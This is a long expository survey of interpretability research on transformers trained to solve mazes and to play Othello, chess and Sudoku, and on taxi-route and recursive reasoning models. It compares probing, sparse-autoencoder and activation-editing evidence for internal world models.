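Stan and Terry can't mark the route at their separator tokens, because the target comes after the adjacency list. The separators can hold only information that doesn't depend on the target, such as partial routes or distances. The models would have to do any marking at the last few tokens of the prompt or along the path. Jirpy holds most of the map at the path marker, so it could in principle mark the route inside the vector at that token.

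### Training on several steps at once

If next-token training encourages the shortcut that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe, a different objective might help. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) tested one that hides a random subset of the tokens, from none to all of them, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. For example, if 02, 12 and 22 are hidden, the model has to fill in the path between 01 and 21, and looking up the neighbours of the previous cell is not enough.

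They trained models with 8 million parameters on 100,000 depth-first-search mazes of each size, generated with the library used for Jirpy and Stan. On new mazes, the percentages of paths exactly right were:

| Training objective | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Multi-step | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 |

The models trained to predict the next token often went through walls or ended in the wrong place. When the multi-step model made errors on 30×30 mazes, it usually took a wrong turn or two, then went back and found the right route. It solved 85.5% of a different set of 30×30 mazes, compared with 70.2% for a 175-million-parameter next-token model that had also been trained on written-out traces of A* search.

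The two models differ in architecture as well as training objective. The multi-step model has an encoder, which normally lets all prompt tokens attend to each other, so tokens in the list could use the target. The next-token model is a decoder, like Stan. Nolte and colleagues chose the decoder because next-token training did worse with the encoder-decoder on 10×10 mazes, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the gap. Data may also matter, since the next-token model fitted its 10×10 training mazes while its accuracy on new ones stalled at around half, and Jirpy's training set was 50 times larger.

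Nolte and colleagues did not examine how either model finds its path. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides some related evidence, though it is also only correlational. It measured how much information the activations before the output share with the model's later decisions on path-finding tasks. After training to predict several tokens at once, this shared information was spread slightly more evenly along long paths, and accuracy on them was higher, perhaps because the model predicted the hard early steps better.

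### Whether a causal map implies search

A causal map alone is not evidence of internal search. An adjacency head that looks up the current cell's connections also relies on the map, as does a rule that avoids dead ends. Switching on 00-10 in the example should make either kind of model step straight to the target. An edit far from the current cell that still changes the next move is better evidence of search.

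Decoding the next few cells of a path with probes would not show that a maze transformer uses them to compute its output. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to output the digit at position D of a number N in base B. Probes could read the intermediate results of the textbook formula, such as N/B^D, from the token for D. But when Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions read from that token with values from another problem, the answer changed only if the two problems differed in D. Changing N or B had no effect, so the output was not using the quotient from that token.

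*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations at individual squares in a chess network. Replacements at squares to which pieces would move later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the current move. The equivalent in a maze would be to show that replacing the activations at cells several steps along the route affects the model's first choice.

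Terry is the better candidate because each connection has its own feature. The experiment needs pairs of mazes that are identical near a fork but require opposite turns there. In the 3×3 example, replacing 12-22 with 11-21 changes the correct move at 01 from 02 to 11. Both mazes are loop-free and have eight connections, so both are familiar in form and length. In larger mazes, the difference could lie many steps beyond the fork, and both branches could be long enough that neither dead ends nor the direction of the target reveals the correct turn.

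If Terry's choice followed the maze only when the difference was within a step or two, Terry would be using local cues. If it failed beyond about five steps, Terry would probably be using a single backward chain. If it succeeded well beyond five steps, Terry would have to combine partial routes or use some measure of distance.

To distinguish backward chaining from merging, researchers could copy activations from one maze's run into another's, one layer and position at a time, and measure the probability of each branch. If Terry chains backward, the path marker should hold successive cells back from the target, and these states should be interchangeable between mazes that share the cell. If Terry merges partial routes, replacing a separator's partial route in the middle layers should change the branch it chooses, even though the first-layer map stays the same. Blocking attention from the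 path tokens to separators in the middle of the route would show whether Terry reads the route as it chooses or relies on earlier computation. Running the same tests on an untrained copy of Terry would show how much of any pattern comes from the method.

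## Comparison with models trained on Othello, chess and Sudoku

The method of probing a transformer for an internal map and then editing that map comes from work on the board game Othello, which is older and more thorough than the maze studies. The Othello results show how well such edits can work. They also give grounds for an objection to the maze results, since a maze prompt, unlike an Othello prompt, already contains the whole map.

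### Decoding a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the central four. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. The random-move version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained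 network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

The list of moves doesn't directly show most of the board. If black opens with C5, the disc on D5 turns black. If white replies with C4, the disc on D4 turns white. Neither D4 nor D5 has a token, so the model can only determine their colours by working out the flips.

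Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against 26.2% on an untrained network. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

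Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when each square was labelled mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with 75.0% at best for black, white and empty. In the example, D5 stays black after both moves, but it is "yours" when white is about to move and "mine" when black is. Reading its colour from a mine-or-yours direction would mean reversing the sign every turn, which a single linear direction can't do. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got nearly the same accuracy at each layer and found that the linear probe also works on a one-layer Othello model.

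A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it between a floor, the accuracy of a predictor that uses only a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the best accuracy the full input allows:

```
share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's floor comes from a predictor that uses which player placed each disc but doesn't simulate flips, and it gets 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black, white and empty gets 74%, so it recovers (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20, or −0.30, of the gap between floor and ceiling, and its accuracy is no evidence that the model computes the board. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty gets 99% against a floor of 81% and recovers 92% of the gap.

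Garg's nonlinear probes for black and white recovered only 45%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported a 1.7% error, which would correspond to about 92% on the same scale. The lower figure probably reflects how Garg fitted the probes, which suggests that the choice of probe can matter as much as the choice of labels.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on only 2,000 random games, the models chose illegal moves 34% to 77% of the time. After training on the full set, every model's error rate was below 0.1%. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% even with the full set.

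Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that turns one model's final-layer vectors into another's. The aligned vectors were very similar, and matching accuracy reached 99%, even without paired examples to learn from. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. But final-layer vectors feed directly into the output, and all the models had learned to output the same legal moves, so their vectors could be similar for that reason alone. The result does show that Othello competence does not depend on one architecture. The maze studies, with their four models, can't yet show the same for maze solving.

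### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 interventions, each consisting of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. Legal play could reach only half of the edited boards. To make each edit, they used gradient descent to adjust the residual stream at the latest move until the nonlinear probe gave the new state. They did this after the fourth layer and every later one.

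They scored each edit by the model's next-move predictions. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones left out. After the edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Its predictions without the edits averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same edited boards.

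Every illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so an edit with any error on this measure has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

```
x' = x + α · p_d
```

Here p_d is the linear probe's direction for mine, yours or empty, and α sets the strength. Flipping a disc left 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by pushing towards empty left 0.02, against 2.73. By the same reasoning as before, at least 95% of the flips and 99% of the erasures were exactly right. The gradient method did no better, with 0.12 errors for flips and 0.11 for erasures.

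Both groups found that editing one layer was not enough. In one example from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier ones left behind, or that the network can repair its own computation after a disturbance.

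Spies and colleagues removed each maze connection only once, after the first layer. The Othello results make it more likely that some of the removals in Terry failed because later layers restored the connection. Researchers could test this directly by deleting the connection again after every layer, as the Othello researchers did with discs, and seeing whether the success rate rises.

### Sparse autoencoders on Othello and chess models

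Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and over 500 on a chess model of the same architecture. The chess model learned from 16 million human games in standard notation and outputs a legal move 99.8% of the time. They scored the SAEs on facts that a good dictionary should capture, such as "there is a knight on f3", using two measures. Coverage is the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction measures how well the features that are at least 95% precise for some fact jointly recover the board.

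| Measure | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The column for random weights is the control that the maze studies lack. These measures depend on the true board, unlike the usual aggregate scores, and they clearly distinguish a trained network from a random one.

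Even on the trained models, coverage is only about 0.5, while in Terry a single feature identifies a connection almost perfectly. This may be because a separator token in a maze holds only one connection, while the latest move in Othello holds the state of all 64 squares. In Othello, the sparsity penalty then favors features that represent common groups of discs. These features are precise but miss many boards, which fits the low coverage and high reconstruction. If this is right, an SAE trained on Jirpy's path marker, which holds most of the maze in one vector, should also find few features for single connections.

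Some chess features represented more than the positions of pieces. One was active whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood, and another responded to moves that answer a check by creating a pin. The maze dictionaries have no known feature of this kind, such as one for dead ends.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge et al., 2024) used dictionaries on Othello-GPT to trace predictions back to the earlier features that contributed to them. It did this by decomposing the token embeddings and the output of every attention and MLP layer into features. This avoids patching, which can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The method could trace Stan's or Terry's choice at a fork back to particular connections, which is the part of the computation that nobody has yet explained.

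### Many local rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but not how it computes that representation. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that it probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule, in the first two layers, shifts the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the latest move is A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is often right, but when it is wrong, for example because B4 belongs to the other player, later layers have to correct it.

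The step from board to legal moves looks similar. For 75.2% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found an MLP neuron in the middle or late layers that detects the pattern with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing one of these neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for neurons that follow simple rules. They fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, counting from zero. They then removed the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value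 in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The average drop in probability was only about twice as large in the first group, so the neurons do what the trees describe, but other parts of the network do it too. Singh and colleagues also note that Othello-GPT has circuits for passing on changes of ownership that no rule of this kind describes.

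Commenters on the post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues discussed whether a large set of rules counts as a world model. One argued that any fast parallel computation looks like a set of rules from the inside. A chess or Othello program written with loops also runs as a long series of local checks, and if a machine made all the checks at once, no trace of the loops would remain. Another noted that Othello-GPT could hardly work any other way. A complete board for an earlier move exists only in a late layer, too late to help compute the current board, and simulating a game move by move would take up to 60 steps, while the model has eight layers.

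The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg supports this reply. It requires only that a simple function of the network's internal state gives the board and that the output depends on it, however the network arrives at that state. Rules that help to build the board are therefore compatible with a world model. Rules that bypass the board count against one, and Othello-GPT seems to have some of these as well. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a cruder rule may be enough. But edits to the model's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the model still uses the board.

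The same distinction applies to mazes. A rule that avoids dead ends still uses the map, while Jirpy's tendency to step through a wall onto the target seems to come from a rule that does not.

Othello-GPT's errors may also be detectable from its activations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows over the game to 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. A detector that used no labels, only the distance the residual stream moves from one token to the next, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measuring the distance between SAE activations instead raised this to 75%. They left causal tests to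 future work. A similar comparison on Jirpy, between steps through walls and steps through open passages, might show whether its activations reflect the wall it has just crossed.

### Mazes and Othello side by side

| | Mazes | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states outright | every connection, the origin and the target | the square of each move, in order |
| The model has to compute | which two cells form a connection, then the path | which discs each move flips, then the legal moves |
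| Does the state change? | no | yes, with every move |
| Where the map is | one connection at each separator (Stan, Terry); most of the map at the path marker (Jirpy) | the whole board at the latest move |
| Unit of the map | a connection | a square that is mine, yours or empty |
| Edits that work | adding a connection (35% in Stan); removing one, less often, in Terry | flipping a disc (at least 95% exactly right); erasing a disc (at least 99%) |
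| Edits that fail or lack a test | removing a connection in Stan | placing a disc on an empty square |

The success rates in the table are not directly comparable. An Othello edit needs only one correct prediction, and the researchers repeated it at several layers, whereas a maze edit is made at one layer and has to produce a whole path. A fairer comparison would repeat the maze edit at later layers and score only Stan's first move after it. Some of the gap between 35% and 95% would probably remain, since Stan's map is clearly harder to edit than a board held in one vector.

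Several maze findings have counterparts in Othello. In both cases, first-layer heads gather the information used to build the map. Othello-GPT's first-layer heads copy each move to later positions, and the vectors they write for a played square point almost opposite to the linear probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. This resembles the match between Stan's heads and its SAE features. Some of Othello-GPT's heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, much as Stan's heads specialise in even or odd cells.

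Stan's ability to use a map with more connections than it saw in training also has a parallel in Othello-GPT. In the benchmark of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the edits worked as well on unreachable boards, which Othello-GPT never saw in training, as on ordinary boards. Stan's failure on longer prompts has no parallel there, because an Othello game never has more than 60 moves.

Nobody seems to have tested the asymmetry between adding and removing in Othello. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs to the other player and erased discs, but did not place a disc on an empty square. Erasing a disc is the closest equivalent to removing a maze connection, and it worked slightly better than flipping, so removal is not generally hard in transformers.

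The two kinds of removal differ in a way that might matter. Spies and colleagues set a connection's feature to zero, which removes the evidence for an open passage but adds no evidence for a wall. Nanda and colleagues pushed towards "empty", which is nearly the reverse of "played". With a large enough α, that push cancels the evidence that someone played on the square and adds evidence for the opposite. The maze equivalent would be to subtract more of a connection's direction than the separator contains. An SAE never produces negative activations, but researchers could still move the residual stream that way. If Terry's removals then succeeded more often, the asymmetry would result from how the researchers made the edits.

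### Is the maze map trivial?

A maze prompt lists every connection, so a network's internal map of the maze could be just a copy of its input. By contrast, Othello-GPT has to infer the colours of the discs, because its input doesn't include them.

The contrast is real, but the two tasks do not divide neatly into one that requires copying and one that requires computing. Some facts about an Othello board can also be read directly from the input. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its token has occurred, which a linear function of the input can check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. By this criterion, Othello-GPT's representation of disc ownership is learned, but its representation of empty squares is not. The map of a maze also meets the criterion, since no linear readout can recover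 it from the shuffled list.

Binding two cells into one connection is a much shorter computation than tracking disc flips in Othello. Stan and Terry do it in the first layer, whereas the accuracy of the mine-or-yours probe in Othello-GPT rises gradually, from 90.9% at the first layer to 99.6% at the seventh. Maze maps are easier to build, so they are weaker evidence about how much a transformer can infer, but they are not mere copies of the input.

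A harder problem is to show that a probe has found bound connections and not something simpler. Garg's floor suggests how. For a maze, the obvious simple description is how many times each cell occurs in the list, which says how many connections the cell has but not which ones. In the 3×3 example the counts are:

```
1 3 2
1 1 2
2 2 2
```

These numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole maze. Three corners have a count of 2, so both of their possible connections must be open. That gives 01-02, 02-12, 12-22, 22-21, 21-20 and 20-10. Cells 12, 21 and 10 now have all their connections, so 11-12, 11-21, 10-11 and 00-10 must be walls. Cell 00 needs one connection, which can only be to 01, and the last connection of 01 must go to 11.

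So a network that only counted cells and never paired them would still hold all the information about this maze. Other mazes are ambiguous, such as the two nine-cell corridors with identical counts, and a linear probe could not carry out the whole chain of deductions. But a probe that reads a plain sum of cell vectors could score well above chance. This matters most for Jirpy, because a head that added up the list at the path marker would put these counts there. Probe accuracy on Jirpy should therefore be compared with that of a linear probe on the cell counts. A stricter test would use only pairs of mazes with the same counts but different connections, where counting alone does no better than guessing.

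This doubt applies less to the separators in Stan and Terry, since the weights of Stan's heads show that these heads bring the two cells of a connection together in one place. The edits also show that later layers use the result, because Terry's path went through the wall when Spies and colleagues switched on a connection that the prompt omitted.

The maze map is the clearer case of an emergent world model, meaning one that the output does not already contain. A maze model outputs only the next cell, while Othello-GPT outputs all the legal moves, which reveal a good deal about the lines of discs around them. Othello does better on causal completeness, meaning that the world model determines the whole output. The legal moves depend only on which squares are mine, yours or empty, so an ideal Othello-GPT would need only a perfect board, while a maze model also needs the target and its current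 position. Neither network's map is always reliable. Stan's fails when the list is too long, and the accuracy of the Othello probes drops towards the end of the game.

### Sudoku and the unit of the map

Models trained on Othello map the board internally square by square. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) show that a network trained on a grid does not always form such a map. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each sequence lists the clues, with one token per filled cell, and then a solver's steps, including its wrong guesses. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

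In the Sudoku work, three sets of linear probes were trained on the network's activations at the marker that ends the clues. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. Probes for which digits could still go in a cell were perfect in the middle layers, as were probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or 3×3 box. The first result is relevant to the triviality objection because it shows that information in a prompt does not automatically become part of the network's internal map. The prompt states the digit in each clue cell in a single token, yet a linear probe cannot read it reliably from the activations.

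The directions of the candidate probes indicate that the network stores the state by row, column and box, the groups that the rules of Sudoku refer to. A digit can go in a cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If the network has a separate direction for each row, column and box, all perpendicular and equally long, the direction for a cell is the sum of three of them. The directions for two cells that share one of these groups should then have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and those for two cells that share two should have 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none.

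To test whether the model uses these directions, they took 300 puzzles in which it was about to place a digit in a cell. They edited the activations so that the digit seemed to be already in that cell's row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. An edit that simply broke the computation might also do this, so the new predictions are better evidence. After edits at the third and fourth layers, the new top prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 73–76% of cases. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the rule.

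By the strict criterion, though, this map is less learned than the maze map. A digit is in a row if any of nine possible tokens has occurred, and a linear function of the input can count those tokens. The Sudoku model clearly uses its map even though the map is easy to compute, so it helps to ask separately how learned a map is and whether the model uses it.

Kniazev and Fijalkow cite the maze work as a case of one feature per cell, like Othello. That fits the probes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which tested each cell and direction separately, but the SAE features in Terry represent connections between cells. Connections are roughly comparable to rows in Sudoku, because the rules of each task refer to them. In a maze, a path may go from one cell to the next only if the two are connected.

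The cosine test would also work on mazes. If a connection's direction is the sum of two perpendicular cell vectors of equal length, then 00-01 and 01-02, which share a cell, should have a cosine similarity of about 1/2. If the network has a separate direction for every connection, the similarity should be near zero. Judging by its heads, Stan should give the first result. Terry's heads are harder to interpret, but the similarities between its decoder directions would show whether its single clean feature per connection is a sum of two cell vectors.

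## Where decodable maps and behaviour come apart

In Terry and Othello-GPT, researchers read a map from the activations, and when they edited the map, the output changed to match. Tests on other path-finding models in 2025 and 2026 showed that a network doesn't always use a map that a probe can read, and that a network that produces bad routes can still have a map.

The first conclusion also fails on simpler tasks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that process nested brackets. Probes can read the nesting depth, the most recent bracket still open and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance has almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the most recent open bracket ruins it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds a mismatch in both directions in vision transformers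 that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations leaves the prediction unchanged. Replacing their activations in the middle layers changes the prediction, although probes recover little about the count there.

One reason for such mismatches is that a linear probe can recover complicated targets even from random features of an input, given enough dimensions, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out. In their digit task, Darade and Thorat could accurately decode some steps of the textbook formula before the model was trained.

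### A maze solver that keeps revising its answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by revising an internal state many times. Its mazes are 30×30 grids with one token per cell, which marks the cell as blocked, free, start or goal. Walls are blocked cells, and the input has no adjacency list. HRM outputs the whole grid at once with the path marked on it.

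For every cell, HRM keeps a low-level vector and a high-level vector, and updates them in turn:

```
low  ← f_L( low, high + x )
high ← f_H( high, low )
```

Here x is the embedding of the input maze, and f_L and f_H are four-layer transformers in which every cell can attend to every other. Each step consists of four low-level and two high-level updates. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, ran the released model for 16 steps and decoded a path after each. The share of mazes with a valid path was 24.7% after the first step and 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%.

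Linear probes on either state distinguished blocked cells from free ones with 100% accuracy from the first step, and identified cells on the shortest path with nearly 99% accuracy at the last step. The token at each cell already encodes whether the cell is blocked, so the floor on the scale that Garg proposed for Othello probes is 100%, and the perfect score doesn't show that the model recovered anything. Another probe predicted whether the model's final path was valid with 95.7% accuracy. Since about 92% of the final paths are valid, a probe that always predicted "valid" would probably have done almost as well.

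To find out whether HRM uses what the probes read, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction w from the state:

```
z' = z − (z · w) w
```

This removes the component along w and leaves everything else unchanged. The share of valid paths barely changed, and removing random directions had about the same effect. So a probe can decode the walls perfectly from a direction that the model does not need.

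This doesn't show that HRM doesn't need information about the walls, because the same information may lie along many directions, and removing one would leave the rest. Probes trained on different random splits found fairly similar directions for blocked cells, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. For dead ends, the average was 0.02, although the probes reached 83.5% accuracy, so many unrelated directions seem to decode dead ends about equally well.

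### Removing features and replacing whole states

Rodrigues and Kang then trained SAEs on HRM's states, with the same dictionary size and sparsity penalty as the SAEs for Stan and Terry. They ranked the features by activation strength, set the top 50 to zero, decoded the result and let the model continue. On 300 mazes, this lowered the share of valid paths by 2.99 percentage points. Zeroing 50 random features lowered it by 3.35 points, which was not significantly different (p = 0.18). They conclude that HRM's computation is spread across its state and that no small set of features matters most.

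A simpler explanation for the near-equal losses is that both conditions replace the state with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, while Rodrigues and Kang compared them with the untouched model. If the reconstruction alone causes a loss of about three points, any set of 50 features will seem equally important.

Their other figures fit this explanation. In the dictionary they analysed, 1,799 of the 2,048 features never activated or did so less than 0.1% of the time. If they drew the random features from the whole dictionary, about 44 of every 50 would have been nearly inactive, and removing them should have done almost nothing. In a Sudoku version of HRM that they trained with more exact gradients, the two conditions caused drops of 29.64 and 29.63 points, which would be very unlikely if the damage came from the features removed. The experiment lacks a control run on the reconstruction with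 no features removed. Spies and colleagues ran this control on Stan and Terry, and the token error stayed the same.

The largest effects came from interventions on a whole state:

| Intervention on HRM's maze states | Change in valid paths (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Set the high-level state to zero at every step | −32.5 |
| Set the low-level state to zero at every step | −8.5 |
| Replace the low-level state with one from another maze, at one step | −43 to −56 |
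| Replace the high-level state with one from another maze, at the last step | −26 |
| Remove the 50 strongest SAE features | −2.99 |
| Remove 50 random SAE features | −3.35 |

Replacing the high-level state before the last step had little effect. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the path while the model works on it, and that the high-level state matters most when the model outputs its answer. Probing did not reveal this difference, because probes could decode whether the path connects start and goal about equally well from both states (92.3% and 94.5%).

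The replacements show that the low-level state matters but not what it contains, because the valid-path rate falls whether the model draws the other maze's path or produces nonsense. In Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang found that a replaced state shifted the answer towards the other puzzle. A similar test for mazes could count how many cells of the new output lie on the other maze's route.

How much either state appears to matter also depends on the measure. Setting either one to zero at every step changed the share of correctly labelled cells by less than one point, because most cells only repeat the input. In the same runs, the valid-path rate fell by up to 32.5 points.

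### Why Stan and Terry are a different case

HRM also solves mazes, and its readable features turned out not to matter, but this result may not apply to the maze studies because the experiments tested different things. Spies and colleagues used decision trees to find the feature for a particular connection, then checked whether editing it made the model produce the one path that fits the edited maze. Rodrigues and Kang took the strongest features, whatever they represented, and checked whether the path was still valid. In Stan, ranking features by average strength would favour those active at many tokens, such as the generic semicolon feature, over a connection feature active at a single separator token.

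Matching features to facts might not have changed the HRM result, however. On Sudoku, Rodrigues and Kang looked for features that track one property of a cell, such as a clash in its box. They required a feature's correlation with that property to be more than twice its correlation with any other, and no feature met this threshold. The leading one had a correlation of 0.41 with box clashes and 0.40 with another property. They report no such search for mazes, where a blocked cell is a much simpler property.

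HRM also receives the maze more often than Stan and Terry do. Every update to its low-level state adds the maze input x, for a total of 64 times over 16 steps. If an edit erases a wall from the state, the next update can put it back. This is an untested inference from the equations. Terry's failed removals may have a similar cause, if its later layers gather the deleted connection from the list again.

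Replacing HRM's states at step 4 with those from another maze reduced valid paths by 43 points, even though HRM still received the correct maze in many later updates. Zeroing the low-level state at a single step never reduced them by more than 4.5 points. So HRM seems able to refill an empty state but not to correct one that belongs to another maze. If so, writing in false information is a much stronger test of HRM than removing information. The equivalent of adding a connection would be to push one blocked cell towards "free" in both states at every update and see whether the path goes through it.

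### How far a change at one cell spreads

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how widely a disturbance in HRM travels. They added random noise to the state at one cell v and measured how much the state changed at every cell u. Their locality score is the share of the total change that stays close to v:

```
locality(v) = Σ_(u near v) change(u) / Σ_(all u) change(u)
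```

For mazes, "near" means at most one step away along the path. A disturbance that spread evenly would score 0.026. HRM's high-level state averaged 0.373 over 50 mazes, about 14 times as much. The high-level state of the Tiny Recursive Model, a relative of HRM that uses one module for both kinds of update, scored 0.580. By a later cycle of that model, the score for the same disturbance had dropped to 0.039, close to that of an even spread. Each update therefore mostly changes a cell and its neighbours on the path, and repeated updates carry the change across the maze.

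Miyanishi and Morimura ranked HRM's SAE features by how much removing them changed the model, instead of by strength. One of the features they found acts mainly on a pair of corridors. This suggests that HRM can contain readable structure even though its 50 strongest features were no more important than random ones. Miyanishi and Morimura present such cases as hypotheses, and many other influential features had no clear link to a corridor.

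Adding noise to a cell shows where an effect travels, but the score measures changes in the internal state, so it doesn't show whether the output path changes sensibly. An edit that opened a blocked cell would test that directly. The locality result gives a reason to repeat the edit at every update, before the surrounding cells can undo it.

### A taxi model with impossible streets

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network has no map because it produces bad routes. The best-known example is a set of transformers that Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as north or south-east, but, unlike a maze prompt, no map. The network therefore has to store 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in its weights and work out the current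 position from the moves.

One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and the third contained random walks. By the usual standards, the models trained on each set had learned the map, because they chose a legal next move nearly 100% of the time and a linear probe on the last layer could identify the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

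Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow many moves later, so a good test has to compare longer continuations.

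The compression test uses pairs of rides that have the same destination and reach the same intersection by different routes, so exactly the same continuations should be legal after both. It samples the model's continuations of one ride and checks whether the model also gives them non-negligible probability after the other. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. A companion test measures whether the model distinguishes rides that end in different states, and the random-walk model was almost perfect on it.

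They then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes that the random-walk model had generated. An algorithm started from the real intersections and added the streets needed to explain the routes, using real streets wherever possible. The resulting map included streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) said the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

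Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model might represent the map correctly and only make occasional errors. They took correct routes, changed moves at random at the model's own error rate, and reconstructed the map from the altered routes. The result was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map reconstructed from the model's routes. But this control covers only errors that are independent of one another. If the model's estimate of its position is briefly wrong, its next moves may match the real streets around the wrong intersection. The reconstruction algorithm would then have to add false streets to fit that whole stretch of the route.

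### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analyzed the activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. To get a direction for each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits to it and subtracted the overall average. To read the taxi's position, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

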